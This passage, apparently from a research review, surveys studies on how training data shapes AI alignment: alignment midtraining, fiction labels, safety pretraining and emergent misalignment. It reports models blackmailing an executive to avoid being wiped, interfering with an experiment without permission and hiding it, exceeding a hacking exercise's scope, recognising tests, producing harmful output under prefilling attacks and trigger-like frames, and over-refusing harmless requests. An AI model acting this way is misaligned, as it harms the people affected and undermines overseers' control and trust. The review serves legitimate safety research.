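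Results from the final-stage models support the sceptic's view, at least on whether early exposure is necessary. Adding aligned documents only at the end used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate was 15% for models given the documents only at the end and 13% for models given them throughout. The two rates were level when the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

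Timing still seems to matter, since aligned documents in midtraining alone left a rate of 24%. For misaligned documents, timing determined whether the finished model was better or worse than the unfiltered one. No obvious rule covers all these cases. Each condition was a single training run, which cost around $35,000, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Content mattered a great deal when the timing was the same. One of two fiction-only mixtures that Tice and colleagues tried in midtraining consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. It contained 881 million tokens, compared with roughly 500 million in the main set of aligned documents, but was much less effective.

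The other mixture contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly invented token. When the prompt identified the model as this being, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The comparison is weak because the model trained on the stories had also trained on filtered data, and filtering alone had lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

A novel is mostly scenery, plot and other characters, so it contains few descriptions of how an AI behaves. The main documents consisted almost entirely of such descriptions, set in the situations that the test covered. Tice and colleagues also suspect that a model of this size could not generalise from a kind companion on a raft to a decision about deceiving its developers. Their negative result therefore applies to long stories in small models, and more direct stories might work better.

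### OpenAI's test with a reasoning model

A study of this kind does not show what happens in a stronger model after the heavy reinforcement learning developers now use. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers took 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, from the set Tice and colleagues had published. They trained one copy of the model on aligned documents, another on misaligned documents, and a third on neither.

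OpenAI then trained all three on examples and by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. It left out safety training because that could have masked or amplified the effect of the documents.

On the two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often and the model trained on misaligned documents chose it least often, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

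The pattern did not hold across seven chat-based tests, including tests of deception in real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. On five, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. On a sixth, which tests concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained with misaligned documents behaved better. The aligned documents had a clear advantage only on a blackmail test.

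Results were no more consistent on tests in which the models acted as agents. Aligned documents led to the best scores for refusing to collude with another agent and for not falsifying logs, but to the worst score for checking a long document. The three models' average scores across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

Misaligned documents did not make the model behave worse than the untouched copy on any of the chat tests, and both kinds of document substantially improved its behaviour on blackmail. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the self-fulfilling hypothesis, in which a model copies whatever AIs do in its training text. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model, whatever the AI in them did. The documents may also have made the model better at recognising tests, which the experiment did not control for.

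OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. The fading of the effect still matters, because if the only lasting difference is on questions that closely match the documents, an assistant's answer to a two-option question is a poor guide to what it will do with someone's files.

### The blackmail test as a dramatic story

Anthropic's researchers traced a failure in a finished assistant back to its cause. In a test the company published in 2025, an AI agent reads a firm's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

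In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) favour the explanation that the model in the blackmail test fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that an agent uses. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued with what an AI in such a story would probably do. The researchers also considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether the behaviour had spread from training in other skills.

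Some of the support for this is indirect. The shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, describes a reduced version of post-training on a small Claude model. If the rewards were causing misbehaviour, it should have risen during this training, but it fell slightly and then levelled off.

A more informative test varied the AI's name in another scenario, where it had a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had linked good conduct to the character of Claude, and that using another name weakened the link. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name accounts for only part of the misbehaviour.

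They then tried to change the expectations themselves. They gave a base model a description of how Claude should behave and had it write stories about superintelligent AIs that behave that way. The stories were plainly fictional and did not involve blackmail or the other test scenarios. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained only on the transcripts.

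A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, narrated an AI's thoughts as it set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to earlier training documents reduced blackmail and related misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the emphasis on psychological health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

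In the best-known result, a large set of stories combined with documents about Claude's constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the stories. In a related series of experiments, blackmail kept falling as the set of documents grew to 350 million tokens, so the quantity of text was probably part of the cause.

The benefit also survived reinforcement learning. When Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a small Claude model to be harmless, the versions with the constitution documents kept their lead over those without them. This training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, unlike the mathematics and coding training that OpenAI used.

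In another experiment, the team found a more efficient remedy than stories. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The assistant seems to learn more from examples of its own conduct than from stories about some other AI, as the earlier distinction between transcripts and novels would suggest.

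### How later Claude models score

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning that none of them resorted to blackmail. Anthropic credits a mixture of constitution documents, better conversations and more varied training environments, so the result cannot be attributed to the stories alone.

The score overstates the progress of some of these models. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Models pretrained after Anthropic published the test could also have learned about it from the web.

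Models still misbehave in other simulated jobs. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put models in charge of an AI experiment that the models had already objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.5 in eight, but both told the team every time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

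The problem also extends beyond simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards were off.

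A model may also score well because it noticed that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge model reviewed each transcript with access to Mythos's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, recognising the test appeared to have influenced Mythos's behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether that made the behaviour better or worse. If older models treated the blackmail test as fiction and newer ones recognise it as a test, neither result directly measures how a model would behave in a real office.

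### Gating and spillover in the same experiment

Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail seems to describe a frame-gated disposition. In this account, something in the prompt evoked a dramatic story about an AI, and the model behaved as it had learned to from such stories. Kyle's affair, the imminent wipe and the incriminating email are all familiar plot devices. A mundane prompt, such as a request to sort Kyle's expenses, would presumably not have had the same effect.

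The effect of the training stories looks like spillover. The stories were obviously fiction, but whatever the model learned about that did not stop them from influencing how it behaved as an agent with an email account and a job to do. Similarly, stories about superintelligences that never mention invoices might change how a hospital's AI assistant acts when it finds a bookkeeper's false invoices just as she is arranging to replace it.

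These two readings are compatible if the relevant frame is "a story about an AI" and the blackmail test falls inside it. The new stories would then have changed the model's predictions about how such stories go, and the change would have shown up in the test because the model treated the test as such a story. The effect would not have spread beyond the frame, but the frame would be wider than a human reader's idea of fiction and would include some real workplace situations where things go wrong.

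OpenAI's results fit this reading moderately well. Its blackmail test, adapted from Anthropic's, was probably the most story-like of the chat tests, and it was the only one on which aligned documents clearly produced better results than misaligned ones. But one test out of seven could stand out by chance, and misaligned documents also reduced blackmail compared with no documents.

There is some evidence of a wider effect. Kutasov and colleagues ran a broad automated audit of Claude's behaviour, and the constitution documents improved the results. Those documents were mostly non-fiction, though, so the audit does not show that stories alone would have helped. A researcher could test this by training one model with the stories and one without, then giving both the same task in a dramatic version and a routine one. If the stories improved behaviour only in the dramatic version, their influence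 would be gated by dramatic framing.

An effect limited to stories could still reach users, since a model can treat a prompt as a story even when it isn't fiction. One of TurnTrout's commenters quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which an early version of the model mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an experiment on AI deception. The model had picked up details from an invented scenario about a misaligned AI and used them to describe its own situation.

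The name "Claude" also works as a frame. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude models trained on the constitution documents answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Opus 4.5. So the models learned part of what the documents taught as being about a character called Claude, and did not fully apply it to themselves.

### Why the three studies differ

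| Study | Model | Added text | Later training | Where aligned text clearly helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens on AIs facing choices | Example conversations and preference pairs, with some safety data | Two-option questions |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340 million tokens from the same collection | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety data | Two-option questions and a blackmail test |
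| Kutasov and colleagues | Sonnet-class and Haiku-class Claude models | 14 to 350 million tokens of stories and constitution documents | Chat transcripts, then in some runs reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Blackmail and similar agent tests, and a broad audit |

The type of test probably explains most of the disagreement. OpenAI found the same ordering as Tice and colleagues when it used the same questions, and it found that aligned documents helped on a version of Anthropic's blackmail test. The results diverge mainly on tests that the other two teams did not run, such as deception in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Tice and colleagues had no results for agents because their models were too weak to act as agents.

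Model size is a less convincing explanation. A small model may depend more on close matches between its training text and the test, which could account for the failure of the rewritten novels. But Anthropic found that stories helped in much more capable models, so the effect does not simply disappear in larger models. None of the teams ran the same experiment on models of several sizes.

Later training is harder to rule out. OpenAI's reinforcement learning improved behaviour on every chat test except blackmail, and by the end it had a greater influence than the documents, so it may have hidden any effect they had. Anthropic's harmlessness training had the same aim as its documents, so the two could reinforce each other. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning of this kind, so their finding that the effect persists may not hold for assistants trained with a lot of it.

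The documents also differed. In the first two studies, they described what an AI did and why it rejected the alternative. Anthropic's documents described one character at length, including its reasons and its inner life, and many used the name the assistant would later have. Training OpenAI's model on the constitution documents, or Claude on the documents from Tice and colleagues, would show how much these differences matter.

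### From AI characters to human villains

All three studies left text about human villains, such as murderers, swindlers and dishonest bookkeepers, in the data, except where the keyword filter happened to catch it. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure what it had learned from human crime. It scored closer to chance than the other models on the personality questionnaire, and Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI should behave.

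Human villains probably have a weaker effect. The test questions stated that the model was an AI, and the documents that changed its answers were about AIs in the same situation. Even the rewritten novels, in which the good character was an AI, had little influence on it. A human fraudster in a thriller resembles the assistant less than Huck's AI companion does, and faces different temptations.

An older piece of evidence points the other way. *Influence functions* estimate which training documents did most to produce a particular output. In an example that TurnTrout's essay cites, a model expressed a wish to remain functional, and the most influential document was a script featuring an AI called HAL 9000. Bronson Schoen pointed out in a comment that the second most influential document had no AI in it and was about a man close to dying of thirst, too weak to crawl away from a snake.

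Schoen concluded that the model could understand self-preservation without any stories about machines. This conclusion concerns what the model knows, and one ranking cannot show that the text about the man and the snake made any model more inclined to resist being switched off. The ranking does suggest that removing every fictional AI from the data would leave much of the relevant material in place.

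Stories about humans could also affect the assistant indirectly. Kutasov and colleagues wrote their stories around human psychological skills because they believe that what a model learns about personas comes largely from human psychology. If they are right, the model learns from human characters which traits go together, such as ambition and ruthlessness, and text about AI influences which of those traits it associates with an AI.

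## Fiction labels, warnings and condemnation attached to harmful text

Harmful text often comes with some sign of disapproval. A thriller about the hospital bookkeeper may open with a label saying that its characters are fictional, while an investigator's report criticises her scheme step by step. Or the thriller may contain no disapproval, while newspaper editorials condemn invoice fraud in separate documents. A human reader can learn from any of these that the fraud is wrong, but a model might learn the scheme with or without that attitude.

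Two groups of experiments test the effect of labels. In one, researchers train models on false claims and check whether the models accept them. In the other, they change how harmful web pages appear in pretraining text and check whether the models refuse harmful requests. The results seem to conflict at first, because labels do almost nothing in the first group but help a lot in the second.

### Labels on false claims

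In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents that assert false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In one condition, every document began and ended with a strongly worded warning that it was untrue. Penman then asked the model about the claims, without the documents or the warnings in the prompt, and had another model judge the answers. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as false.

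| Planted content | Documents without labels | Documents labelled as untrue | No labels, gradient edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| A fictional dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 fictional novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented things | 7% | 12% | 94% |

On average, the models treated the claims as false about 9% of the time with labels and 15% without them, so the warnings gave no overall benefit. The dentist case raised the 15% average considerably, and its result varied widely with the order of the documents.

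Models easily follow such warnings when the warning and the document are both in the prompt. Penman suggests that training differs because the warning contains so few tokens compared with the document. Another, simpler reason may be that next-token training teaches a model what tends to follow a warning, and here the document went on to assert the false claim that Sheeran won. Treating that claim as false would not have helped the model predict the rest of the text.

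The scoring may exaggerate the failure, because it counted an answer as accepting the claim even if it only added consistent detail, such as opening hours for the dentist's practice. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street usually knows that he is fictional. This objection doesn't apply to the Sheeran claim, which concerns a real person and a real event.

All four tests concern facts rather than behaviour, which is the worry with villains. On behaviour, Penman cites an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of misbehaviour marked as forbidden. The model misbehaved almost as often as one trained on the same examples without the mark.

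### Editing the gradient

The last column of the table comes from a method that changes what the model learns from the text without editing the text. During fine-tuning, each document produces a *gradient*, which indicates how to change the model's parameters to make that document more probable. Penman built small networks, called Goggles, that add a correction to the gradient before the parameters change. The corrections affect only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra parameters attached to the frozen model.

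Penman trained the Goggles in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of Qwen3-8B learned from unlabelled documents while the Goggles corrected its gradients. In the outer loop, Penman compared the copy's answers with those of a teacher, and adjusted the Goggles to bring them closer together. The teacher was the original model with the source paragraph in its prompt and an instruction to treat the contents as fictional. The quantity to minimise was

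$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_s \left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}}(s)\right]$$

where $s$ runs over points in the inner training and KL measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities are from their target. The first term covers questions about the planted claims. The second covers unrelated questions, on which the copy should answer as the original model does, and Penman gave it equal weight by setting $\lambda = 1$.

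This training used about 4,000 invented subjects and some existing sets of documents. Penman then froze the Goggles and applied them to documents outside that collection. Penman reports that models then identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time, though the four results in the table average 88%. Scores on two general question-answering tests stayed within the margin of error.

A second version attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In models trained with this version, 79% of the answers that rejected claims about the dentist named that source, and no answers to neutral questions mentioned it. So a model can store a claim with a fairly specific account of where it came from.

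However, the attitude came from the teacher's answers and appeared in none of the documents. Penman also tried a more direct method, training the model to match the teacher's answers while it learned the documents. This worked at least as well, at 95% for Sheeran and 100% for the dentist. The main factor seems to be whether training includes examples of how to answer questions about the fiction. Ordinary pretraining text has some of these, such as encyclopedia articles on novels, but a thriller's copyright page doesn't provide one.

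Penman hopes the method will let developers train a model on text about misbehaviour without the model adopting that behaviour. This remains untested, since the experiments tested only factual claims, using adapters on a single 8-billion-parameter model.

### What makes a model accept a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied which features of a document make a model believe its claims. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to plant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for instance that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They counted a fact as deeply believed if the model also relied on it in indirect tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and defended it when challenged.

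They started from poor documents with vague statements, contradictions and unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude revise them in different ways. Stating the claim more directly and making the documents agree with each other substantially strengthened the model's belief in the claim, while making them look more realistic had much less effect. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a wider range of document types barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the claim when answering indirect ones.

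The apparent authority of the source made almost no difference to belief, which was about equally strong whether the documents cited real experts, invented experts or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the change also made the documents more generic.

These results make the failure of edge labels less surprising, since a disclaimer may do as little to weaken a clearly stated claim as a famous institution's name does to strengthen it. The results also suggest that commentary throughout a document should work better than a label, because it would make the text less direct and less consistent. Slocum and colleagues did not test this, as all their documents supported the claim.

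The researchers also put the same short, meaningless tag in front of every document, did not train the model to predict the tag, and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text. These steps made the model much less likely to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations, but it still accepted the fact when asked. A fiction notice might likewise stop a model from spontaneously talking about invoice fraud without changing its response to someone who asks for help with it.

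### Documents trained behind a tag

A tag can also state the claim itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They wanted a model that would accept any new fact placed in the tag. They computed the loss only on the document, as with the web-address labels.

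An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag. The original model met this standard 9% of the time on simple questions about facts from outside the training set. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general relationship between the tag and the text after it.

This belief was weaker than the belief that ordinary document training produces. Sutradhar and Roger compared their tag-trained model with separate models, each trained on untagged documents about one fact. Their model came close to these models on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates. It abandoned the belief more often when a user insisted that reliable sources disagreed, and when a question assumed the true fact.

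The most relevant result for frame-gating comes from a small test used to choose a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. When the tag was present, the model accepted the false facts equally often at all three rates tested. When the tag was absent, its answers at the lowest rate stayed the same as before training, but at the two higher rates it came to accept the false facts as well. The documents and tags were identical, so the learning rate determined whether the model accepted the facts only when the tag was present.

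A tag that states a fact is very different from a fiction notice, because the document is consistent with the tag but contradicts the notice. Still, the experiment shows that models can learn to use a label at the edge of a document when it helps predict what follows. A notice that reads "this is a novel" helps with prediction because novels differ from reports. A model could therefore learn to tie a thriller's style and events to the notice, even if the notice taught it nothing about whether the fraud was wrong.

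### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on harmful content. To pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters, they used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then treated the harmful pages in several ways.

The researchers had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the pages that scored 1 to 3. One original was a web page showing a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, with only a caption and some site text. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The researchers instructed the model to give explicit context before any sensitive idea and to make every sentence safe when read alone. A fiction notice, by contrast, leaves each sentence of the document unchanged.

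Maini and colleagues turned the worst pages, those with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They varied the speakers' names and roles, so that a teacher might refuse a student. They then turned these dialogues into "moral education" texts, which are articles and educational web pages that teach the same lessons.

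After safety post-training, all the models, including the one pretrained on raw web text, refused nearly every harmful request. They differed after the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics, which tends to make models refuse less often. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
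| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added as well | 8.4% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly worse, which fits the earlier finding that some exposure to 4chan posts made toxicity easier to control. Rewriting then lowered attack success by about 10 points, refusal dialogues by a further 8.5 and moral education by a further 5. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but on these figures it brought the smallest. Each component was added on top of the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show how well any of them would work alone.

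The refusal dialogues resemble the test, in which someone makes a harmful request and the model should decline, so part of their benefit probably comes from practice at the task. The moral education texts are better evidence about attitudes. An article on why fraud hurts hospitals contains no request or refusal, yet adding such articles still made the model refuse more often.

### Tags inside harmful text

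The last and largest drop in the table involves a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at about one in 20 positions in harmful passages and never in safe text. The model learned to predict the token like any other, so the probability it assigned to the token became a running estimate of how harmful the text was.

They used that estimate in a decoding method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the unsafe token. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% therefore probably reflects both the tags and the decoding method. The approach only requires the model to recognise harmful text, not to disapprove of it.

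In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tagged training text with scores based on human preferences and trained models to write conditionally on those scores. According to Maini and colleagues, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did, in models with about 100 million parameters. Maini and colleagues also found that, after the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when tagging was done during pretraining and 30% when it was done only during fine-tuning.

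Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, but varied when the interventions began. They trained their models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start or after 20% or 60% of training. Models with a later start trained only on safe text until then, and another model trained only on safe text throughout.

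With ordinary decoding, the base models were safest when the measures began after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Earlier starts also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the models' internal activity, especially with tags.

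A later start also means less rewritten text in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues point out that more rewritten text did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. But these results don't identify a single best time to tell a model that something is harmful.

### Regular safety reflections

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier label each one as safe or unsafe, with a category such as violence. They inserted these labels into the document as short "reflections", each directly after the segment it judged. After each unsafe verdict, they added the token that normally marks the end of a text, so that the model would learn to stop there.

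On a test that asks base models to complete harmful prompts, a standard model with 1.7 billion parameters had an attack success rate of 9.9%. Reflections reduced this to 2.9%, and adding a short hint about the next segment reduced it to 1.0%. Li and colleagues took the completion prompts from Maini and colleagues, whose own standard base model had a rate of 44%, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

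The benefit disappeared when post-training did not continue the habit. Li and colleagues tested this with a *prefilling attack*, in which an attacker writes the first few characters of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

| Where the reflections appeared | Harmful compliance under the prefilling attack |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
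| Both | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining helped only when combined with reflections in post-training. Maini and colleagues likewise included some tagged examples in their post-training. Even a judgement repeated throughout the pretraining text may therefore not influence the finished assistant if ordinary post-training follows.

The frequency of reflections also mattered. In smaller models, harmful compliance under the same attack was 21% with a reflection every 100 words, 39% with one every 300 and 33% with one every 1,000, so compliance did not rise steadily as reflections became less frequent.

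Li and colleagues also built a world of invented drugs to find out what a model learns from condemned text. In this world, stating that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable, since patients need to know about side effects, but starting from heart failure and naming a drug that causes it is harmful. When the researchers removed all the harmful statements from pretraining, the model still gave the harmful answer in 30.6% of prefilling attacks. It had combined the side effects it knew with the pattern of harmless statements that also went from a side effect to a drug.

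The rate was higher, at 43.0%, when the harmful statements were kept but each was rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous. It was 7.6% when the harmful statements were removed and reflections were added. So condemnation in the same passage did not stop the model from learning the harmful content or from producing it under attack. The model was tiny, the text was templated, and the rewriting was much cruder than the conversation about the postcard.

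These methods can also make a model refuse too much. Li and colleagues found that SafeLM, the public model from Maini and colleagues, was helpful on 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for their standard model and 96.0% for their model with reflections. SafeLM refused to help with an advertisement for nappies and to write an itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

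That drawback may not come from the pretraining text, since SafeLM's post-training also differed. Sam and colleagues used the same post-training for all their models and found that starting the safety measures earlier slightly improved compliance with harmless requests under ordinary decoding but led to slightly more refusals with SafeBeam.

### Why labels fail where other methods work

The studies differ in where the attitude appears, how often it appears and what the researchers measured.

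| Method | Where the attitude appears | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Penman's warnings | Once at each end of the document | Whether the model treats a claim as false |
| Rewritten pages | Throughout, in place of the original text | Whether the model refuses harmful requests |
| Refusals and moral education | In documents of their own | Whether the model refuses harmful requests |
| Harmfulness tags | At about one position in 20 of a harmful passage | Refusal, with decoding that avoids the tag |
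| Safety reflections | After every segment | Refusal under attack, and harmful completions by base models |

Much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. A model could learn every detail of the invoice scheme and still refuse to explain it, which would fail Penman's kind of test and pass the others. In the drug experiment, for example, the models had the harmful knowledge, but the reflections mostly stopped them from giving it out.

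Repetition probably matters too. Maini and colleagues would have inserted about 50 tags in a harmful passage of 1,000 tokens, whereas Penman's documents had two warnings regardless of length. A novel's chapters can also be split into separate documents, so the model may be trained on the chapter with the fraud without the notice at the front of the book.

Where a label is placed affects what the model has to learn to predict it. A reflection after each segment gives the model practice at recognising harm, but a warning at the start doesn't, because the model hasn't processed the text yet. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because Penman's documents also ended with a warning. Those warnings followed every planted document, so a model could predict them from the subject alone. Li and colleagues' reflections varied from segment to segment, so the model had to assess the content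 to predict them correctly.

Rewriting differs from labeling because it removes the original text. A model trained on the parent's explanation of the postcard never sees the page without commentary. The success of rewriting is therefore not evidence that a model can train on an endorsement of harm and discount it because of a label.

### Condemnation in other documents

In ordinary pretraining text, much of the condemnation of fraud appears in separate documents from the thrillers that depict it. None of these experiments isolates that arrangement, with harmful passages left unchanged in one set of documents and condemnation only in another. Moral education comes closest because it consists of separate documents, and it reduced attack success from 25.1% to 20.0%. But Maini and colleagues seem to have added it to a mixture in which most of the harmful originals had already been removed or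 rewritten. The experiments that added positive stories about AI to unfiltered web text had this arrangement, but they concerned AI characters rather than human crime.

Condemning harmful acts in separate documents may help. The drug experiment shows that models combine information from different documents, and Slocum and colleagues found that direct, consistent and varied documents change what a model accepts. A large set of articles against fraud would be all three. However, a base model can already explain why fraud is wrong, so more articles may teach it little, and being able to explain this does not by itself make the model avoid fraud.

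Condemnation in separate documents could also strengthen gating, much as the ordinary answers did in the bird-name experiment. Suppose a corpus has 100 fictional and 100 non-fictional passages about fraud, and 60 of the fictional ones and 30 of the non-fictional ones leave it unopposed. The contrast between the frames is then 30 percentage points. If a developer adds 200 editorials against fraud, the non-fictional rate falls to 10% and the contrast grows to 50 points, even though the stories are unchanged. The numbers are invented, but the direction follows from the definition of contrast.

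The refusal tests mostly use plain requests, which resemble non-fiction, so a model would do better on them whether it had learned to oppose fraud everywhere or only outside stories. To tell these apart, a researcher could train several models on the same thrillers and vary only the condemnation, putting it in a notice at the front, in the narrator's comments, in separate articles or nowhere. Each model would then take both the office-memo and crime-novel versions of the hospital-ledger test proposed earlier. If separate articles reduced fraud only in the memo version, the model would have learned from them to oppose fraud only outside stories.

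## Fine-tuning tests of educational, coding and role-play framing

Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less compute than pretraining several models on the same thrillers, so researchers have used fine-tuning to put the same harmful content in different frames and compare the results. In most of these experiments, the content is the assistant's reply to a user, and the frame is a teacher's request, a coding template or an instruction to play a role.

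### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on programming requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. The users did not ask for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

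Dubiński and colleagues describe two control datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The educational control is informative because only the frame changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on the educational version did no harm because a well-meaning assistant might also write insecure code for a teacher. The explanation is the same under the persona selection model. This evidence alone would suggest that a professional frame makes harmful content safe to train on.

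The standard evaluation for emergent misalignment has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another model judges the answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with each question wrapped in text resembling the educational requests, in which the user was preparing materials for a class and wanted the answer "for legitimate purposes only".

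GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, as in the original study. With the educational wrapper, an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, and the rate was much higher on some questions. One answer about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the wrapper, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the misbehaviour.

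GPT-4o showed little of this. After the same training, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the educational wrapper and 0.4% when the question came inside a template for a web application. The experiment doesn't explain why the two models differ, and a result from one of two models is weak evidence for a general rule about educational framing.

It is also unclear which part of the wrapper mattered. The training requests asked for vulnerable code, whereas the wrapper said the answer would contain no intentional errors. The models may have reacted to the classroom setting, the stock phrase about legitimate purposes, or both. In any case, the frame that kept misbehaviour out of ordinary answers had also become a cue for it in GPT-4.1.

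### Harmful examples among ordinary ones

The educational dataset had no examples without the educational frame to contrast with the framed ones. Dubiński and colleagues built in a contrast with their poisoned fish recipes, and gave each of the eight standard questions a version about fish or the sea.

When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only to the sea-related versions of the questions. It did so 8.7% of the time on the fishing-trip question, 4.3% on the question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% on the question about choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the behaviour had spread beyond cooking.

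GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous, and these answers became more noticeable at 30%. The same kind of data made another model misaligned almost only when the frame was present.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the original insecure code with everyday chat requests and helpful replies, so the harmful and ordinary examples had little in common. They tested the models with and without a system prompt, which is a developer's standing instruction to the assistant. The prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string and did not mention security or harm.

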